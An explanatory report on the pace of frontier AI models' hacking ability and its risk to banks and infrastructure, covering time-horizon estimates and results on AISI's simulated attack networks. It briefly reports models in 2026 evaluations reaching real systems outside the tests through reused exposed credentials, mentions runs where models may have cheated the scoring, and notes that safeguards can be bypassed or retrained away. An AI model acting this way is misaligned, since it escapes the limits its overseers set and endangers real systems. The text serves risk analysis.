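# How fast the hacking ability of frontier AI models is rising, and what that means for near-term risk to banks and critical infrastructure

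## What is being measured, and how it connects to risk

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Their cyber-offence capability is how well they can find weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them and carry an attack through to its goal. Successive generations have become much better at this, and in 2026 it became a pressing question whether the rise is steep enough to change the risk to banks, power grids and waterworks within the next few years. In April the AI company Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected technology and security companies because it could find and exploit flaws (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. In November Richard Horne,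 head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws that companies were finding. On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network it had ever built. The NCSC then judged in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

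### The stages of an attack

An attack on an organisation's network usually runs through four stages. The attacker finds a weakness, builds a way to exploit it, moves from the first computer to others on the network, and achieves the goal, such as stealing data, making a fraudulent payment or stopping a machine. This is a simplification, since MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, has 14 categories of step, and attackers skip some and repeat others (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*).

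NIST, the US standards institute, uses "vulnerability" for a weakness in a system, its security procedures or its internal controls, so the term covers a setting that an administrator got wrong as well as a programming error. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability to do something unauthorised. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares an exploit to a crowbar.

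A patch is a software change that repairs a vulnerability. In the best case, someone reports the flaw privately, the developer writes and releases a patch, and each user installs it. Attackers also learn of the flaw from the release, and can target anyone who has not yet installed the patch. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a vulnerability before it is repaired on a given system. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could repair it, so there is no patch to install. NIST's *Zero-Day Attack* defines such an attack as one that uses a flaw nobody on the defending side knew about.

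Attackers often don't need zero-days. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) cites the NCSC's 2026 annual report, which says that even state-linked hackers frequently got in through flaws that already had a patch. The article also reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Counting the zero-days a model can find therefore leaves out much of what makes it useful to an attacker.

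Besides ordinary information technology, power plants and waterworks run operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. An intruder in a utility's office network still has to get into those computers and make them do something harmful. But operational technology is often old, and IAPS notes that its developers may have stopped issuing patches, in which case any newly found flaw will stay unfixed.

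### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Discovery and exploit development are separate abilities, and an attacker who starts from an unknown flaw needs both. Discovery means finding where a program can go wrong, while exploit development means making it go wrong in a way that benefits the attacker, such as by letting them run their own code. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, emphasizes this distinction.

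There can be a large gap between demonstrating a software flaw and using it in an attack. Security researchers often demonstrate a flaw with a proof of concept, a small piece of input that triggers it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof of concept establishes only that the flaw is real and reachable, and that an attacker may still be unable to do any harm with it. On one benchmark of known flaws in a browser component, all the models reported in the paper could trigger the flaws, but only the more recent ones made progress towards turning them into usable attacks.

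The distinction matters for risk because the two abilities help different people. Discovery helps whoever finds a flaw first, and a software company can search its own code before anyone else does. Exploit development mostly helps attackers, but Epoch AI observes that a model which can build an exploit can also check that a suspected flaw is real, which saves maintainers from chasing false alarms. A model that improved only at discovery might even make systems safer, provided maintainers fixed flaws as quickly as they were found.

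Skill at both is not enough to carry out a whole attack, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, sets separate criteria for exploits and whole attacks. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is above "High", if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

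### What the tests cover

The simplest common test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string. Cybench, a widely used collection, has 40 of these tasks, all from competitions for human professionals. The tasks measure whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a small, prepared setting, without having to cross a large network.

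A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can try a whole attack. AISI's earlier ranges contained an attack route that the designers had planted. Zero Energy, the range that OpenAI's models solved in late 2026, had no planted route, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

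A model's score on such tests depends on its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. A token is a word or part of one, and the budget is a rough measure of effort and cost. IAPS reports that performance improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget on its ranges from 10 million tokens to 100 million. A model that fails at one budget may therefore succeed at a larger one, and an attacker with more money may get further than the tester did.

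Testers also tend to measure models without the safeguards that apply to public versions. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access rules meant to keep a deployed model from helping with attacks. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse certain requests, sets tighter limits for accounts it considers risky, and monitors use. AISI had these protections disabled for Zero Energy to measure what the models could do, not how much of that ability an outsider could reach. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts.

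Such safeguards are much less effective for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing, and no company controls their access to it. The time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed frontier model is therefore a rough upper limit on how long safeguards can keep that level of skill from attackers.

### From capability to loss

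None of these tests measures risk, which depends on people, targets and money as well as on models. Murray and colleagues supply the missing link with a calculation that insurers and nuclear engineers would recognise. For each kind of attack,

expected loss per year = number of able attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

"Able" has to include willing, because many people who could attack a bank never will. If an attack has several steps that must all work, its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of working, given that the earlier steps have worked.

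To isolate what AI adds, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) subtracts the loss that would have occurred anyway. With N for the total number of attempts, P for the chance of success and h for the harm per success, the added loss is

(N with AI × P with AI × h with AI) − (N without AI × P without AI × h without AI),

summed over all kinds of attack. Its standard calculation lets AI raise the number of attempts and, for some kinds of attack, the chance of success, and keeps the harm per success fixed. That last choice is cautious, because a more capable attacker might move on to larger victims. But it fits the official British view reasonably well: the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors and to leave their goals much as they are.

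As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups can rob regional banks by hacking them. Each group makes 20 attempts a year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is 100 × 20 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. If a new model raises the number of capable groups to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the expected loss rises to $200 million a year, of which AI accounts for $180 million.

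In a second version of the invented bank example, there are still 100 groups, but AI raises each group's attempts from 20 a year to 200. Every theft still needs people who can move the stolen money through accounts and turn it into cash, and the groups together have only enough of them for 20 thefts a year. The groups break into ten times as many banks but complete the same 20 thefts, so the loss stays at $20 million. In the formula, the chance that an attempt ends in a theft falls from 1% to 0.1%, which cancels the tenfold increase in attempts.

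Bottlenecks also arise within an attack. Perfecting a step that already works half the time can at most double the attack's chance of success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, reports a pattern of this sort in two OpenAI models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100% and the score on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities from 85% to 100%, while the score on evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. These scores are averages over separate exercises, but if they were the success rates of three steps in a single attack, the attack's chance of success would have risen from about 41% to 52%, and every remaining failure would be due to failed evasion.

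When an attack is held back by the lack of one scarce ability, a model that supplies it can raise the total risk abruptly, even if the model's general skill has grown steadily. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies one main bottleneck for programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. They need very high-quality exploits that require no action by the victim and work on widely used software. The paper estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. This estimate rests partly on a pilot survey that GovAI conducted in 2025, before Claude Mythos existed. When AI removes a bottleneck for everyone, another takes its place. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that once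 attackers and defenders have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will lie in whatever people still do better than AI, such as recruiting insiders or tampering with physical equipment.

Murray and colleagues then put numbers into the formula for nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to sabotage of large infrastructure. In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss, though no single factor drove the increase in all seven. The sizes of the increases deserve little trust, and the researchers advise against using them for decisions. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the scenarios. A language model simulating experts gave estimates for the rest, and on the one scenario that both covered, their predicted increases could differ more than tenfold. The direction of the change is more interesting, because estimated losses rose again for a hypothetical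 AI that could solve everything in two benchmarks, one of which was Cybench. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview, released about four months after the paper, had already essentially reached the maximum score on Cybench.

That model omits two things that matter for banks and utilities. It assumes attackers have full access to an AI's abilities, although the researchers note that a factor could be added for the chance of getting past safeguards. It also leaves out most of what defenders might do in response.

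### Two speeds

The rise in AI hacking ability is steep enough to change the risk if attackers gain usable capability faster than banks and infrastructure operators can find and fix their weaknesses and recover from successful attacks. When defenders can respond, neither the level of AI capability nor its growth rate is enough to determine the risk. Usable capability excludes abilities that safeguards effectively block. Recovery speed matters because a bank that restores its payments within an hour suffers less damage from each successful attack than one that needs a week.

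To see why the comparison of speeds matters, suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers need 21 days to build an exploit for a newly published flaw and a bank installs patches within 14. The bank fixes the flaw before they can use it. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, they have up to 13 days to use the flaw, even though the bank patches as fast as before. A waterworks that patches every three months was already exposed for up to ten weeks, and that rises to almost thirteen.

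The time real attackers need may be shrinking on about this scale. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). IAPS cites a British government estimate that models' cyber capability was doubling every four months.

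Opinions differ on whether attackers or defenders have the natural advantage. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. The head of the G20's Financial Stability Board has voiced similar concerns. Six weeks after Chismon's remarks, the NCSC's annual report stated that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can monitor and change them, but added that they would have to invest to realise it. These positions are compatible, because defenders can have a structural advantage and still adopt new tools more slowly. The outcome therefore depends on how much time they have. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that many AI companies' safety rules require them to watch for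 capabilities that could tip the balance towards attackers.

Tests of successive models, together with the dates at which open-weight models catch up, show fairly directly how fast capability grows and spreads. The evidence is weaker on how fast defenders repair and recover, and on how often attackers succeed in the meantime, because it comes from records of patches and incidents, which have large gaps. Attackers publish little about their failures. Murray and colleagues point out that victims can report only the attacks they detect, and sometimes keep quiet about those to protect their reputations.

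## Tests that measure the length of task a model can complete

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it can complete with a stated chance of success. Scores on a fixed set of hacking puzzles can show that one model is better than another, but they don't give a rate of progress that applies to other sets of puzzles. METR, a research non-profit, introduced time horizons for software tasks in March 2025, and others soon applied them to hacking. Most published figures for how fast models are improving at hacking come from this method.

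### From test results to a time horizon

The testers begin by collecting tasks. AISI has a "narrow cyber suite", in which each task tests a few skills in a self-contained setup. By July 2026 the suite had 96 tasks, in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. Of these, 18 suit a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten.

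The next step is to find out how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and times them, typically with about four attempts per task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives a single slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is about 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid timing for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

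METR measures a task's length by timing people who know almost nothing about the system beforehand. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelance contractor, not by someone who knows the project. For most office work, this makes models look better than they would be on the job. This baseline may suit hacking well, since an outside attacker also starts with little knowledge of the target.

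The testers then run each model on every task. METR makes six separate runs per task, with limits on tokens and time, and has people review runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring program. This produces a long list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time. The analysts fit a curve to the list:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log2 h50 − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, h50 is the 50% time horizon, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. Fitting the curve means choosing the values of h50 and b that make the observed results most likely.

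If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. For an 80% chance the odds of success must be 4 to 1, which requires b (log2 h50 − log2 h80) to equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Rearranged, this gives

h80 = h50 × 2^(−ln 4 / b).

The multiplier is always below 1, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and b is 0.69, which means each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The odds are even at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 30 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a steeper curve, say b = 1.39, it would be one hour.

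The same model can thus have a horizon of two hours or half an hour, depending on the threshold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes at 80%. If its b were also 0.69, its 50% horizon would be 64 minutes. The threshold matters much less for measuring the speed of progress. As long as b is about the same for every model, h80 is a roughly constant fraction of h50, so both double at about the same rate.

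The more relevant threshold depends on the attack. If an attack has five steps that must all work, and each has an independent 80% chance, the attack succeeds about a third of the time. At 50% per step, it succeeds about 3% of the time. An attacker who can try again needs less reliability, but retrying helps less than one might expect because a model can fail the same task every time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on METR's tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

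A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. The horizon also doesn't measure volume, so solving a thousand one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An attacker who wants to search a thousand small programs for simple flaws might therefore need a model with only a modest horizon, but a large budget to run it.

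### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, analysts plot each model's horizon against its release date and keep the models that were the best of their time. They then fit

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D),

where t is now calendar time in months, H0 is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time. Taking logarithms gives log2 H(t) = log2 H0 + t/D, which is a straight line with slope 1/D. The analysts draw the best-fitting line through the logarithms of the horizons, and D is one divided by its slope.

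With only two models, D is the number of months between them divided by the number of doublings. For example, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports figures from Lyptus Research, an AI safety group that studies hacking tasks. The horizon grew from 30 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is a 360-fold rise, or about 8.5 doublings, over about 84 months, so D is about 9.9 months. Lyptus' own fit gives 9.8 months.

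Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the near-straight line on METR's plot, which indicates exponential growth, is an empirical finding rather than a result of the method. METR also fitted linear and hyperbolic curves to the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025, but the exponential curve fitted much better.

### The AI Security Institute's estimates

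AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gave the first estimate, a doubling time of eight months. The length of cyber task that models could complete half the time had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so progress was probably at least that fast. All the task lengths in this analysis were experts' estimates.

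By February 2026 the institute's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, this time for the 80% horizon. In November 2025 AISI had put it at eight months for both the 50% and 80% horizons, so the change of threshold does not explain the difference. The periods covered explain more, because the older trend goes back to early 2023, while the newer one starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The two estimates are good evidence that growth has been faster since late 2024, but not that the pace nearly doubled between November and February.

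AISI recalculated the 4.7-month doubling time leaving out each model in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the figure does not depend on any one model. The tasks are the weaker part of the evidence. Every model faced the same ones, so leaving out a model would not reveal a problem with them. AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and few people had attempted those six.

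In spring 2026, two models exceeded the range this scale can measure. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the long tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted its token limit.

A model's time horizon can't be estimated precisely unless the model fails some of the tasks. If it almost never fails on tasks of up to 12 hours, a horizon of 50 hours fits the results about as well as one of 500. AISI estimates the uncertainty by recalculating the horizon on 1,000 random resamples of its tasks and runs. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper end of the range was very high. AISI concluded that both models had substantially outperformed the eight-month and 4.7-month trends, but said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

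Such saturation also makes it harder to rank the leading models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, but that Mythos Preview was slightly ahead on the six longest tasks. This mixed result may be partly due to a change in Mythos Preview itself. After its first tests, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which did better than the original. A plot with one point per release can miss such progress.

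### Lyptus Research and the effect of the token budget

The Lyptus study grew out of a smaller project, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks estimated to take humans between half a second and 25 hours. The best models then had a 50% horizon of six minutes, which had been doubling about every five months. Peters presented the work as a rough research note, done mainly to learn the method. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed its limitations, including that each model had only one attempt at each task.

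The follow-up had firmer human data. Peters, in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, describes Lyptus as an Australian non-profit and says that ten professional security practitioners took part in the study. The Decoder reports that the study covered 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, had 50% horizons of about three hours.

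When Lyptus raised the token budget from two million to ten million, the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, equivalent to ten months of progress at the recent rate. Lyptus took this as a sign that it was still underestimating how fast models were improving.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the extra tokens. According to an unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus gave the larger budget only to the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so those tasks also got a second try. With b at 0.69 and fully independent attempts, a second try alone would lift a 3.1-hour horizon to about 7.5 hours. The true effect of retrying is probably smaller, since models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as GPT-5 did. Even so, 10.5 hours is best read as what the model could reach with five times the tokens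 and another chance, both of which a determined attacker would have.

AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, about the same as the smaller of Lyptus' two budgets. It chose the cap to keep models comparable over time, and acknowledges that both the cap and the simple software through which models use their tools lead it to understate what they can do. On its simulated networks, AISI expects results to keep improving even beyond 100 million tokens. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often on the narrow tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

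A fixed token cap probably also makes growth look slower, because recent models gain more than older ones from a larger budget. The gap between a 2024 model and a 2026 model would then be wider at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Attackers also budget in money, so if token prices fall, they can buy more tokens. Their practical horizon would then grow faster than the horizon AISI measures with a fixed number of tokens.

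The cap may affect comparisons between models less than it affects the horizons themselves. AISI matched each open-weight model it tested with the closed models that performed most like it. The matches stayed the same when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks.

### How hacking compares with software work

METR's data on software tasks can be used to check the cyber figures. AISI calculated from these data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's own doubling times, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), are for the 50% horizon and vary a great deal with the starting date.

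| Source | Tasks | Models covered | Chance of success | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | From early 2023 | 50% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
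| METR | Software | Since 2019 | 50% | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR | Software | Since 2023 | 50% | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR | Software | Since 2024 | 50% | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR's data, in AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The last column is calculated from the growth formula, with t set to one year. Over that year, a doubling time of 4.7 months gives about twice as much growth as a doubling time of eight months.

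METR's estimate of 89 days is the outlier and deserves less weight than the other estimates. METR gave no margin of error for it, though it did give a range of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. In March 2026, after publishing these figures, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had affected its measurements.

The choice of tasks can also change the measured doubling time. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. With the new tasks, estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones mostly went up. One version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. AISI's suite is less than half the size of METR's, so little can be concluded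 from the difference between its doubling time of 4.7 months and Lyptus' 5.7.

The similar rates of improvement in software and hacking lend the estimates a little support, but the measurements overlap. METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, and all three groups tested many of the same models with the same method. The agreement does suggest that hacking skill has grown roughly in step with general coding skill.

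METR's tests stopped giving reliable measurements at about the same point as AISI's. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

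In November 2026 METR published an update that adds far longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

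Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because companies can train them on huge numbers of automatically marked attempts. Much of hacking can be checked this way, since a computer can test whether an exploit works, and a capture-the-flag task has one correct string. The weaker results on judgment are therefore little reason to expect slower progress on the kind of task AISI uses. They might apply to other parts of an operation, such as deciding which of a bank's thousands of computers is worth the risk of approaching.

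### Errors in the human times

Every horizon depends on how long the tasks take people, and those times are partly guesswork. Some errors in them would not change the doubling time. If every task took people half as long as the testers thought, every horizon would halve, and the line on the plot would move down without changing slope.

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons are much less certain. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

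An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. Suppose the best measured horizon rises from 15 minutes to eight hours in 20 months, which is five doublings, or one every four months. If the tasks labelled as eight hours really take an expert four, there were only four doublings, and the true doubling time is five months. Human data are scarcest for long tasks. Besides the gaps in AISI's suite, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause an error of this kind.

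A doubling of the time horizon also may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AISI's cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch, some of the growth around Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have required little improvement in ability, unlike the later growth to many hours.

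### Isolated tasks and defended systems

None of these uncertainties is nearly large enough to reverse the upward trend. The horizon doubles in under ten months in every cyber estimate, and in five or six months in those that start in 2024 or later. The main doubt is what the tasks represent.

Each of AISI's narrow tasks is certain to contain a weakness, and no security team is watching. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert defenders, who could then cut the attacker off. Retries make that more likely, so they could lower a model's chances in practice even though they raise its test score. A model with a ten-hour horizon on isolated tasks therefore may not be able to do ten hours of an intruder's work inside a bank.

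METR's results on software support the same conclusion. Models did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The change in scoring may matter less for hacking, since an attacker needs a break-in to work and has little reason to care whether the code is tidy. But messiness could still lower performance, because real systems are messy too.

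AISI acknowledges that its time horizons do not measure how well models would perform against defended, real-world systems, and that its tasks cover only some of the abilities an attack requires. Its Zero Energy network has stronger security controls, and the leading models still perform differently on it. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

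## Tests on simulated networks

A model that solves isolated hacking tasks may still be unable to combine its skills into an attack. Cyber ranges test this by placing the model in a simulated network of many computers, where it has to complete a chain of steps to reach a goal, such as getting into a protected database. The model also has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover when a step fails. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test specific skills in isolation, while real attacks can take dozens of steps across several parts of a network and occupy human experts for hours, days or weeks.

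### How testers score a range

Testers record how many steps a model completes and how often it reaches the goal. AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones and credits a run for each milestone it reaches. Partial credit lets testers compare models that all fail to finish. Full completions matter more for risk, since an intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps may still fail to steal the data.

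In a long chain, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose every step has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before. Then

chance of completing the range = p^32.

Raising p from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the model's chance of completing the range, from 30% to 60%. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden jump on a test that counts only completions, although the increase in successful attacks would be real.

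AISI also allows up to 100 million tokens per range attempt, 40 times the cap on its narrow suite of isolated tasks. No model can read that much at once, so the testers' software condenses the record of earlier work as the attempt goes on. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. Performance rose log-linearly with computation and showed no plateau, so each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same gain. For example, if a model averaged 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, each doubling would add about 1.8 steps. An attacker can buy more tokens without having any hacking skill.

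### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The next best model in AISI's April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

Mythos Preview completed the range in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

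OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three in ten. A chart of AISI's results in The Decoder shows both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at around 22 steps with 100 million tokens. Two companies had reached about the same level within a few months, so the advance did not depend on anything unique to Anthropic's model.

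A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by this much by chance almost one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also solved a range that the original had failed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

Mythos Preview's results also show that a chain of steps is much harder than the individual steps. The model never failed AISI's longest isolated tasks, of eight to 12 hours, but even its newer checkpoint failed the 20-hour range in 40% of attempts, despite a far larger token budget. The extra length probably explains part of the difference, but a model on a range also has to choose among many targets, and an early mistake can spoil later work.

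### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of technology that runs a plant. It has only seven steps, but it was harder for models than The Last Ones. The original Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5 failed to complete it.

Those early failures were weak evidence that models could not attack industrial equipment, because AISI reported that Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The newer checkpoint later became the first model to complete the whole range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If all seven steps were equally reliable, that would imply a success rate of about 84% per step, compared with 98% for the same checkpoint on The Last Ones. Real utilities vary a great deal in their equipment, so a single simulated plant is a narrow basis for conclusions about them.

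Both ranges were much easier to attack than a well-run network. AISI said they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the attacks started after someone had already gained access to the network. It concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had such access. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to help tell the best models apart.

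### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network's protections included separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and protective software on individual computers. AISI told the models only that their goal was to gain administrative control of the research section. The network had no planted route to that goal, so the models had to find their own.

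GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the test cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt.

| Range | What it simulates | Route to the goal | Defences | Completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
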